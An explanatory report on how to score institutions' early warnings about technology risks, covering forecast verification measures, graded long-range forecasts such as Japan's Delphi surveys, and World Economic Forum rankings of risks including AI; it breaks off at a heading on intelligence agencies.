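# Which institutions have foreseen the risks of new technologies, and what their records say about warnings on AI

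## What does it take to say that an institution foresaw a technology risk?

An early warning about a technology is a public or official statement that the technology may cause a particular harm, made when most people do not yet accept the danger. Such warnings come from intelligence agencies, scientific panels, newspapers, forecasting groups and researchers who answer surveys about their own field. Some prove right, as the warning about chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer did, while others describe harms that never happen. Governments cannot prepare for every harm they are warned about, so they have good reason to ask which institutions have been right before, and how early.

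A collection of famous successes is not enough to show that an institution foresaw a technology risk. Weather forecasters developed most of the measures needed to judge forecasts, starting with an argument about tornado forecasts in the 1880s, and psychologists later applied them to forecasts of world politics. Hardly anyone has applied them to technology risks. The institutions have never been assessed on the same set of questions, and most comparisons between them rely on records compiled afterwards for other purposes.

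### Who issues warnings, and for whom

- Intelligence agencies write assessments for governments and release some of them. In the United States the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, reports every year on threats to national security. ODNI's *2026 ATA* (2026), its latest Annual Threat Assessment, is for Congress and the public.
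- Surveys of researchers collect the views of people in a field on when a capability will arrive or how likely a harm is, mostly for other researchers and for policymakers. In a Delphi survey the experts answer, see the group's answers and may then revise their own.
- Expert panels write joint assessments, usually for the government or international body that convened them. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes one such effort, a report with the UN Environment Programme on trends and signals of change up to 2050. Panels often begin with a horizon scan, an organised search for little-noticed developments that may become important.
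- Journalists write for the general public, often about a danger that a scientist, an official or a victim has already raised.
- Forecasting groups collect probabilities on narrow questions with closing dates and combine them. Until its forecasting programme ended, RAND, a US policy research institute, gathered forecasts from several thousand analysts, subject experts and members of the public to inform its own research and policy analysis.

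Some of these bodies also publish foresight reports, which describe possible futures ten or more years ahead and usually give no probabilities. For example, the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* looks two decades ahead. Its seventh edition came out in 2021.

### Counting hits and misses

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather scientists to scoring forecasts, lists four possible outcomes for yes-or-no warnings. The result is a hit if the event is forecast and happens, a false alarm if it is forecast but does not happen, a miss if it happens without being forecast, and a correct negative if it is not forecast and does not happen.

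Suppose 100 new technologies appear and 10 later cause serious harm. A source flags 20 of the 100 as risks, including 6 of the 10 harmful ones.

| | Later caused serious harm | Proved harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source flagged it | 6 (hits) | 14 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Source did not flag it | 4 (misses) | 76 (correct negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful technologies that the source flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless technologies that it flagged, here 14 of 90, or about 16%. Precision is the share of the source's warnings that came true, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm ratio", which is the share of warnings that failed, here 70%. This ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, so a claim that an agency has "a 70% false alarm rate" needs checking to see which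 measure it uses.

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 60% over 15.6%, or about 3.9. A warning from this source should multiply one's odds of harm by that factor. Someone who starts with a 10% chance that a technology will prove harmful holds odds of 1 to 9. A warning raises those odds to 3.9 to 9, a probability of 30%. If the source gives no warning, the probability falls from 10% to 5%, because four of the 80 technologies it did not flag did harm.

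The 30% equals the source's precision only because the starting figure, 10%, matches the true share of harmful technologies in the example. In a field where 2% of technologies turn out harmful, a warning from an equally skilled source would raise the probability of harm to only about 7%, and more than nine in ten of that source's warnings would be wrong. Precision therefore depends on how rare the harm is as well as how good the source is.

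The percentage of correct calls is an even worse guide. The imaginary source was right about 82 of 100 technologies, but a source that never warned about anything would have been right about 90. John Finley, a US Army sergeant, faced this problem when he began forecasting tornadoes for eighteen American regions in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page by Australian weather researchers, gives his full table. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still useful, because he predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised false alarms on only 72 of 2,752 occasions without a tornado, a likelihood ratio of about 21. His precision was 28%, almost the same as the imaginary source's, but that source's likelihood ratio was less than a fifth of his.

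Finley's table has a number in every cell, but a table for modern tornado warnings cannot, because the number of correct negatives is unknown (Glahn 2005). Technology warnings have the same gap, because nobody keeps a list of harmless inventions that no one worried about. If a historian counted 290 harmless technologies in the example instead of 90, the false alarm rate would fall from 16% to 5% and the likelihood ratio would rise from 3.9 to 12, even though the source had issued the same warnings. The hit rate and precision would not change. Any published false alarm rate for technology warnings therefore depends on someone's decision about which technologies could have drawn a warning.

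A source can also catch more events by raising more false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough figures for this trade-off, using hypothetical curves based on results from forecasting tournaments, where participants compete to give the most accurate probabilities. Researchers selected superforecasters for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on questions that resolved within about a year. To catch half of all events, superforecasters would have to accept a false alarm rate of 16%. They would have to accept 50% to catch 84% of events, and 90% to catch 99%. For the same hit rates, ordinary forecasters would have to accept 31%, 67% and 96%. When superforecasters catch 99% of events, their likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate) is only 1.1, so warnings from a source that catches nearly every event may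 be almost uninformative.

Choosing a point on the curve is a question of values, which Tetlock and colleagues leave to policymakers. Weather scientists give the example of fog at an airport, where missing it is serious enough that forecasters may reasonably over-warn. JWGFVR suggests that the hit rate may then be a fairer measure than scores that heavily penalise false alarms. Someone who warns of catastrophe can defend sounding an alarm in the same way, but this defence does not make the alarm more informative.

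### Probabilities, detail and timing

Sources that state probabilities can be scored more precisely. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated source gives a 20% chance occur. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured the calibration of about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, using over 60,000 of their judgements. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

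Discrimination is how well a source separates events that happen from those that don't, which is different from calibration. If 10 of the 100 technologies caused harm, a source that gave each one a 10% chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

The Brier score takes in both. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

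Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the source gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a source that always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, use this version to score a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. A 75% forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 on their scale and 0.0625 on the one above.

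A forecaster scored by the squared gap does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If they believe that the chance of an event is q but state p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

Stating warnings as certainties would worsen a source's score on the 100 technologies. A source that gives every technology a 10% chance of harm scores 0.09. If the source in the table gave its 20 flagged technologies 30% and the rest 5%, it would score 0.08, a modest improvement that comes entirely from discrimination. If it called harm certain for those 20 and impossible for the other 80, it would score 0.18, twice as bad as the source that gives every technology 10%. That source's 0.09 is also an example of a weakness in the measure. JWGFVR points out that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get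 a good score without any skill. A Brier score for rare harms therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a forecaster who always gives the average rate.

None of these measures records how specific a warning is or how much lead time it gives. Specificity is how much detail the warning gives about which technology will cause what harm, to whom and by when. (In medical testing, the same word means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) Lead time is the number of years between the warning and the harm, or its general acceptance. Earlier warnings tend to be less specific. For example, a remark in 1960 that computers would upset society had decades of lead time but almost no detail.

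The ordinary Brier score rewards delay, because forecasters can improve their average by waiting for better information before they answer, as Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual foresight*. They propose a score that counts errors more heavily as a question nears its close, because they consider late errors harder to excuse. When they applied it and similar scores to data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, they reached different conclusions about who had foresight. However, the new weighting can misjudge early warnings. A person who warns early and later wrongly withdraws the warning scores worse than one who recognizes the risk only at the last moment. A record of warnings should therefore list lead time separately.

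### Why records mislead

A vague prediction cannot be proved wrong. A 2012 report for the European Union predicted that growing interconnection would make people feel empowered as part of a global human community. The EU's own security think tank, the EUISS, later cited this in *What we got wrong* as an example of a statement that is impossible to verify. Hedged wording also makes predictions hard to check. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) suspected that analysts who had written that something "may occur" would remember having meant "probably" if it happened and "probably not" if it did not.

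They also found a partial solution to the problem of imprecise forecasts. Five readers went through a document and wrote down the probability that each forecast's wording conveyed to them. For one sentence in a US intelligence estimate on Iraq, their figures ran from 70% to 85%. Subject experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether each event had happened. Across ten documents and 144 events, the readers' figures matched the outcomes fairly well. Of 34 events that readers put at about 80%, 28 occurred, while of 15 at about 60%, only 7 did. The sample was small and covered only a few countries, with two official estimates and eight documents from private firms. But it shows that imprecise prose can be scored, and that a wide spread in readers' figures is evidence that a sentence meant little. When analysts write down numbers, as they did in a Canadian intelligence study, readers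 don't have to infer them.

A source that flagged all 100 technologies would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its warnings would not help anyone tell which technologies were risky. The futurist Andy Hines admits in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009) that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one right by chance, and may then complain that nobody listened. Hines also graded 107 forecasts that his own team had published in 1997 about the year 2025, and his grades show how much discretion a grader can have. One forecast predicted that energy use per head in the advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines marked it "on track" even though he conceded that, on trends at the time, it would not happen by 2025.

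Hindsight distorts judgements about who foresaw a risk, because it affects which warnings people remember. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior judgement. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show that judging forecasters only after disasters rewards those who always predict disaster. It drew 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who took the same forecast and always added a large constant. Over all outcomes, the skilled forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the only ones the public tends to discuss, the skilled forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

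The same habit gets people punished for not raising an alarm. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people; the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe do best to exaggerate the risk, since they face no penalty for a false alarm.

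That paper's remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster stated and then look at the outcomes. For technology warnings, this means listing everything a source flagged in, say, 1990 and tracking what happened to each item. Most histories of early warning instead start from a known disaster and work back to the person who foresaw it. That method can yield a hit rate if the historian includes disasters that nobody foresaw, but it cannot reveal false alarms. Forecasters' own memories can't supply the missing evidence either. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which political analysts recalled their old probabilities as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been.

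A warning that people heed may prevent the harm it predicts and so appear wrong. After the 1987 agreement to ban chlorofluorocarbons, the depletion of the ozone layer stopped, and EUISS counts this among "successful warnings", along with acid rain and the year-2000 computer bug. If warnings were scored only by whether the predicted harm occurred, each of these would count as a false alarm. Intelligence analysts call this the paradox of warning, and some treat it as proof that nobody can measure accuracy. Lehner and colleagues reply that the paradox can be tested. They propose that independent judges sort forecasts by whether they plainly influenced events, might have done or plainly did not, so that researchers can compare accuracy across the groups. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of the paradox in their ten documents. That is weak evidence about technology, where a warning can lead to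 a ban, but the sorting works just as well there. It also keeps the paradox from becoming a general excuse for wrong forecasts, because anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster has to show who acted and what they changed.

Low-probability warnings raise a separate difficulty, since most of them should come to nothing. If a panel gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated harms, there is a 35% chance that none will occur even if the panel is exactly right. A single outcome may also reveal little about whose estimate was better. If one adviser puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and another puts it at 1%, the absence of a disaster favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, while a disaster would favour the first by a factor of 10. Useful early warnings are often of this sort, because officials who wait until a danger looks probable may have no time left to prepare. Only a long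 series of such warnings, with the probabilities written down, can show whether the source estimates risks well.

### Should anyone score foresight work?

Many professional futurists think foresight shouldn't be judged mainly by its accuracy. Hines reports that when clients ask futurists about their track record, their first response is to change the subject, saying that forecasts are tools for stimulating thought and that the future is so complex that "trying to get it right is futile". The Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics* sets the goal of being "usefully wrong". A guide to good foresight by Foresight4Food (2026) ranks learning and institutional influence above predictive accuracy. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes scenario planners as believing that there are too many possible futures to talk about probability,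 so one can only discuss which are plausible.

The National Intelligence Council set out five scenarios for 2040, and not all of them can come true. Counting the rest as failed predictions would misread the report, whose stated purpose was to "widen the aperture". Calibration and Brier scores can't be calculated for a report that contains no probabilities, and a scenario that never happens may still have prompted a sensible precaution.

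Governments also commission these reports to help set priorities. The council offers *Global Trends* as a framework for policymakers "as they craft national security strategy", and has delivered it to every incoming or returning administration since 1997, according to ODNI's *National Intelligence Council Releases Global Trends Report*. The International Science Council expects its work with the UN Environment Programme to feed into both bodies' medium-term planning. Setting priorities directs attention and money towards some dangers and away from others. Tetlock and colleagues argue that any such ranking rests in part on implicit judgements of probability. The council names the choice of "which issues to cover and emphasize, and which ones to leave out" as one of its main challenges. Twenty years later, anyone can check which of the risks that came to matter were in the report, which were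 missing and how much of the rest proved unimportant.

This seems to me-free ground on which the two camps already meet more often than their slogans suggest.

The Institute for the Future reviews past forecasts to ask what they missed and why. The National Intelligence Council examined earlier editions of *Global Trends* before writing the seventh. EUISS calls foresight a creative exercise that need not be fully accurate, but still concludes that only scorekeeping and regular review will improve it. An essay for the National Academy of Public Administration, a US body that advises government, acknowledges that the usual measures of effectiveness may not suit foresight and treats this as a reason to refine them.

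Researchers have also tried to combine scenario planning with forecasting. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman propose breaking each scenario into drivers and observable signals, turning the signals into questions with definite answers, and asking a crowd of forecasters for probabilities. Analysts would then revise the scenarios as the answers come in. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, also present forecasting as an addition to scenario planning, not a replacement. Under either approach, a foresight report would include some claims that an outsider could score.

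*Global Trends* may have no further editions to score. In 2025 ODNI abolished the group that wrote it and rejected the draft of the next edition. In its *Fact Sheet* on the decision, ODNI accused the group of pushing a political agenda and breaching professional standards of analysis, but gave no figure for how often the earlier editions had been right.

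## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts and large expert surveys been?

ODNI gave no accuracy figure for *Global Trends*, but researchers have graded several other collections of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found success rates from about a third to about 70%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the grading rules. Some graders counted a forecast as right only if the event happened near the predicted date, while others gave credit if part of it had happened decades later. Nearly all the forecasts concern whether a technology will arrive, so a good record on them is weak evidence that the same people can foresee harm.

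### Grading old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' technology predictions from those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

Wise also found that experts had predicted barely better than other people. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was not related at all. The predictions predate large expert surveys, so the finding may not apply to those surveys. Still, it is a reason not to trust a long-range forecast because of the forecaster's credentials alone.

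In *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the most famous works of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, another research organisation. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 meant that the prediction had come true, and grades 3 to 5 meant that it had not happened yet, was wrong or seemed absurd. About 45% of the forecasts passed, with an average grade of 2 or better.

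*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, considers whether 45% is a good result. Muehlhauser found this hard to judge because nobody in 1967 had asked other experts how likely the same 100 innovations were. Some forecasts may have been obvious at the time. Others, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so loosely worded that the judges could not agree on them.

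Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between five to one against and five to one on, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each of the first 100 a probability above 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

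Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even if "a great likelihood" meant only 65 to 90%. They denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this denial to cover the book's broad scenarios and not its list of innovations. His reading seems more natural because the list is headed "very likely".

Their forecasts about computers and communications did far better than the rest. Albright's judges passed about 80% of these, but no more than about half in any other field. Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, and both trends continued. The wording may also have helped. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the four best-rated forecasts, is much easier to satisfy than human hibernation for months or years, one of the four worst-rated.

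The accuracy of military forecasts also varied with the kind of technology. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would appear by 2020, from unmanned systems to guns and missiles. Kott and Perconti rated overall accuracy as quite high, but found a large difference between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. They published in 2018, so they graded the forecasts before the deadline had passed.

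### A stricter test

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took dates into account when scoring forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study from Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, and chose the documents. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them, published between 1964 and 2000. These 16 included the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, UN projections of urban population and two NASA outlooks on space technology. The team could determine the outcomes of 435 of the forecasts.

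A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 41% for those that extended trends without numbers, 38% for computer and economic models, 30% for scenarios and games, and 16% for expert opinion. The last figure is weak evidence about expert surveys in general, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer that was among the first large Delphi surveys. A few of its forecasts described things that already existed. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka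 had been in use since 1942.

The forecasts made with other methods also came from few documents, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effects of the subject and the authors. NASA's *Outlook for Space* and a UN report on agriculture both extended numerical trends, but their success rates were 68% and 20%, respectively.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the study's numbers do not support this for expert opinion. The study estimates that guessing would succeed 21% of the time, while expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed a few extreme cases. The statistical test could not show that experts did worse than guessing, but that does not mean they did better.

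Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for ten years ahead, 36% against 34%. This comparison favours the longer forecasts, because the rule allows an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year forecast. An earlier study by the same firm found that technology forecasts were less accurate beyond ten years.

Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, but this can only describe events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 187 had no recorded date of realisation. Forecasting a technology that never arrives is the most extreme way of being too early, so leaving such forecasts out hides most of the forecasters' optimism.

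### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest unbroken series of large technology surveys. Its government has held one about every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run them since the fifth, in 1992. Other countries have held similar surveys. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) reports an average of about 2,000 participants.

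Respondents in Japan receive a list of "topics", short statements of an achievement such as the development of an HIV vaccine. Over two Delphi rounds, they estimate when each will happen, and NISTEP uses the median year as the forecast.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that in 2009 twelve expert panels graded the topics in the first five surveys. They judged about 70% of the topics "fully realized" or "partially realized" and the rest "not realized". By then the topics from the first survey were almost forty years old and those from the fifth less than twenty.

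It is fairer to compare the surveys after the same amount of time. NISTEP had graded earlier surveys as they aged, and *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, lists the results from roughly twenty years after each one.

| Survey | Graded in | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
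| First (1971) | 1989 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If each survey is weighted by its number of topics, about 18% of topics had fully come true after twenty years and another 53% had partly come true. The 70% figure is therefore correct, but about three-quarters of those successes were partial.

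Partial success could mean very little. In the fifth survey, experts expected artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process by 2017. At the end of 2009, the panels graded that forecast "partially realized". They gave the same grade to a forecast that humanity would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016.

The topics changed, so the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% does not show that Japan's experts became worse forecasters. The Institute for Future Engineering classed 24% of the first survey's topics as short-term forecasts, but under 2% of the fifth survey's. Topics about understanding a phenomenon or about the widespread use of a technology rose from 20% to 33% of the total. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering and has no obvious threshold, so graders often mark these topics as "partly" realised. The institute adds that respondents had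 rated the few fully realised topics from the fifth survey as important, whereas many important topics from the first survey had not come true.

The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because they often could not say exactly when a topic had come true. On individual topics, the experts' predictions were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. They expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993 in the second survey, by 2007 or 2011 in the fifth and by 2023 in the ninth. In early 1997 they predicted that scientists would clone livestock from body cells in 2015, but researchers announced Dolly the sheep, cloned in this way, just after the experts had answered.

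Yokoo thinks the Dolly case shows a weakness of the Delphi method, which reports the median and so may hide a minority who expect a breakthrough. This matters because an early warning is likely to begin as a minority view. Asking people to answer again can make the problem worse, since their answers can converge without the central forecast becoming more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that in a later survey the second round narrowed the range of answers for about half the topics but moved the median for only about a fifth, typically to two or three years later.

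The experts often foresaw a use but not the technology that would provide it. In 1971 they expected a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels, and direct access to databanks overseas. By 1992 they expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004. People got those connections through the internet instead, and the panels graded the ISDN topic as a failure. About 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys had failed at least partly because another technology had appeared. The surveys would have been more helpful for preparing for a broad change than for choosing a technology.

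NISTEP later had more topics graded. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent the doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts and had specialists review the results. About 70% of the topics had come at least partly true. NISTEP followed with its own evaluation, Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, in August 2023.

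The match with the earlier 70% is less close than it looks. The researchers included only 147 topics from the fifth survey, all of which earlier panels had graded as unrealised, and this would tend to lower the rate. They also counted some topics whose targets later surveys had raised. The institute gives the earlier result as about two-thirds, not 70%. Still, the two evaluations support the conclusion that most of the developments on Japan's lists happen in some form within a few decades.

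In 2009, Felix Brandes assessed the Delphi survey that the UK's Technology Foresight Programme ran in the mid-1990s and found that British experts had also been optimistic, tending to expect developments too soon. The Japanese panels' 70% figure does not measure this kind of error, because a topic that came true ten years late counted the same as one that came true on time.

### Why the success rates differ

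| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average grade of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Yokoo | Japan's surveys of 1971–92 | At least partly realised by 2009, whatever the predicted date | About 70% |

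The same forecasts can score differently under different grading rules. In Mullins's statistical sample, 152 of 423 forecasts (36%) came true close to the predicted date. If the date is ignored, at least 236 (56%) came true. Partial credit would raise the figure further. Without partial credit, between 10% and 28% of the Japanese topics came true within about twenty years. The 16% that Mullins found for expert opinion falls within that range, although he used a different grading rule.

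Measured accuracy also depends on which topics the forecasts cover. In Mullins's collection, 18% of economic forecasts and 41% of demographic ones succeeded. Population is easier to project than economic growth because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years are already alive. A collection with many forecasts about population or computers will therefore look more accurate than one about energy or transport, even if the forecasters are equally skilled. Forecasters can also raise their success rate by choosing topics that are easier to predict.

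Mullins's team lacked the time or information to determine whether 326 of its 761 usable forecasts had come true. If vague or obscure forecasts fail more often than clear ones, the 35% success rate is too high. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, contributed one of the 435 forecasts the team did grade, and it failed.

None of these studies can show how much better the forecasters did than an informed person at the time would have done. A success rate of 70% could reflect great skill or a list of easy predictions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to learn from past long-range forecasts and found that most were too vague, lacked stated probabilities or had nothing to be compared with. Even when forecasts were clear, the facts needed to check them were often missing. It found many of the same limitations in Albright's study and in Kott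 and Perconti's.

### Arrival is not harm

An accurate forecast that a technology will arrive may give no warning of the damage it will do. Yokoo lists seven topics that anticipated services on computer networks, all from the first five Japanese surveys. They include hotel bookings, the exchange of second-hand goods, searchable electronic libraries and virtual spaces for the public. These were impressive forecasts of the internet, but all seven describe a benefit or a capability, and none mentions fraud, surveillance or the spread of false information.

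NISTEP uses its surveys to guide science policy, and it words most topics as goals. In its request for experts to take part in the *12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey*, NISTEP (2024) set out about 836 topics reaching to 2055. It asked how important each one was, how Japan compared with other countries, when the topic would come about and what Japan should do to achieve it. An expert could answer all of these questions without having to consider whether the achievement would hurt anyone. Most surveys of AI researchers also cover when machines will reach a capability, though some cover dangers as well.

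Wise is the only one of these researchers to have directly compared predictions about technological change with predictions about the effects of technology. The predictions about effects were significantly less accurate, as one would expect, since they usually come true only if the technology arrives and people use it in a particular way. If a technology had a 50% chance of arriving and then a 50% chance of causing a given harm, a forecast of that harm would have only a 25% chance of coming true.

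Forecasters who ignore a technology's harms may also misjudge whether or when it will arrive. Kahn and Wiener expected engineers to use nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and Albright's judges gave this forecast one of their four lowest ratings. Public concern about radioactive contamination helped to end a US programme to develop such uses. Respondents to Japan's fifth survey expected a practical way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. The panels blamed the forecast's failure on a social problem, not a technical one.

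Mullins's sample includes some warnings. Several of its documents dealt with pollution, resource shortages and climate change, but only 24 of the 435 forecasts were about the environment, and seven of those succeeded. Twenty-four forecasts are too few to judge whether people who forecast environmental damage do better or worse than people who forecast inventions.

Even if all the forecasts had been warnings, these success rates would measure the share of warnings that came true (precision), not the share of serious dangers that were foreseen (the hit rate), because the researchers started from the forecasts rather than from a list of what later mattered. Yokoo concedes that the surveys may have missed important technologies. An institution could therefore have 70% of its forecasts come true and still miss every serious danger of the period.

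### What the *Global Risks Report* has ranked

The World Economic Forum asks people to rank dangers for its *Global Risks Report*, which it has published every year since 2006. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations. Respondents used to rate both the likelihood and the impact of each risk. Since the 2022 edition, the Forum has ranked risks by severity alone, and since 2023 it has published separate rankings for the next two years and the next ten.

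The Forum calls this a survey of perceptions and does not offer the rankings as predictions. The list covers around thirty risks, so almost any global crisis will match something on it. The useful information is therefore how the risks are ranked and how the rankings change.

Pandemics ranked among the top five risks for impact in the 2007 and 2008 editions. Infectious disease rose to second for impact in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but was out of the top five a year later. The 2020 edition, published that January as the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan, ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. In 2021 it ranked first for impact, but by 2023 it had dropped out of the top ten.

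The Forum's respondents flagged pandemics 13 years before COVID-19, a correct warning with a long lead time. But by the time the pandemic began, they no longer gave the risk much weight, and a government that set its priorities by their latest ranking would have put nine other dangers ahead of infectious disease.

The rankings for cyberattacks followed a similar course. Respondents placed cyberattacks among the five most likely risks in 2012 and 2014, but not in the next three editions. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks disrupted hospitals, shipping and factories in many countries. Cyberattacks then rose to third place for likelihood in 2018. In the 2026 edition, "cyber insecurity" ranked sixth for severity over the next two years.

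The Forum's best early warning about technology may be its warning about misinformation. In 2013, three years before false news became a major issue in the US presidential election, it devoted a chapter to "digital wildfires", false information that spreads quickly through social media and causes serious harm before anyone can correct it. The risk later dropped off the list that survey respondents ranked. After it returned, they ranked it outside the top ten risks for the next two years in the 2023 edition, first in 2024 and 2025, and second in 2026. Respondents had completed the survey for the 2023 edition before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 2024 the Forum was linking the danger to AI-generated content and a busy year of elections.

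In each of these cases the ranking rose after an event had drawn attention to the danger. That reaction may be reasonable, since one large cyberattack is evidence that others are possible, but a ranking that mostly follows the news gives little advance warning. The Forum wrote about digital wildfires when few others were worried, and in that instance it seems to have seen the danger earlier than the people it surveyed.

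For the 2017 edition, the Forum asked about twelve emerging technologies, and respondents named AI and robotics as the most likely to have serious negative consequences. The Forum grouped AI with other new technologies in its main list of risks until 2024, when it gave AI its own entry. That year "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th in the two-year ranking and sixth in the ten-year ranking. In 2026 it ranked 30th and fifth, the largest difference between the two rankings for any risk.

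The respondents have thus said consistently that AI will do serious harm, but not soon. Nobody can check the ten-year ranking before 2034. The period covered by the two-year ranking from 2024 has ended, and that ranking implies that 28 other dangers would be more severe up to early 2026. Testing this would require a common measure of the harm from AI, extreme weather, war and the other dangers, and "adverse outcomes" is too broad to supply one. Respondents may also have counted some damage from AI under other entries, since someone worried about deepfakes could have ranked misinformation first.

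## What have intelligence agencies foreseen about technology?

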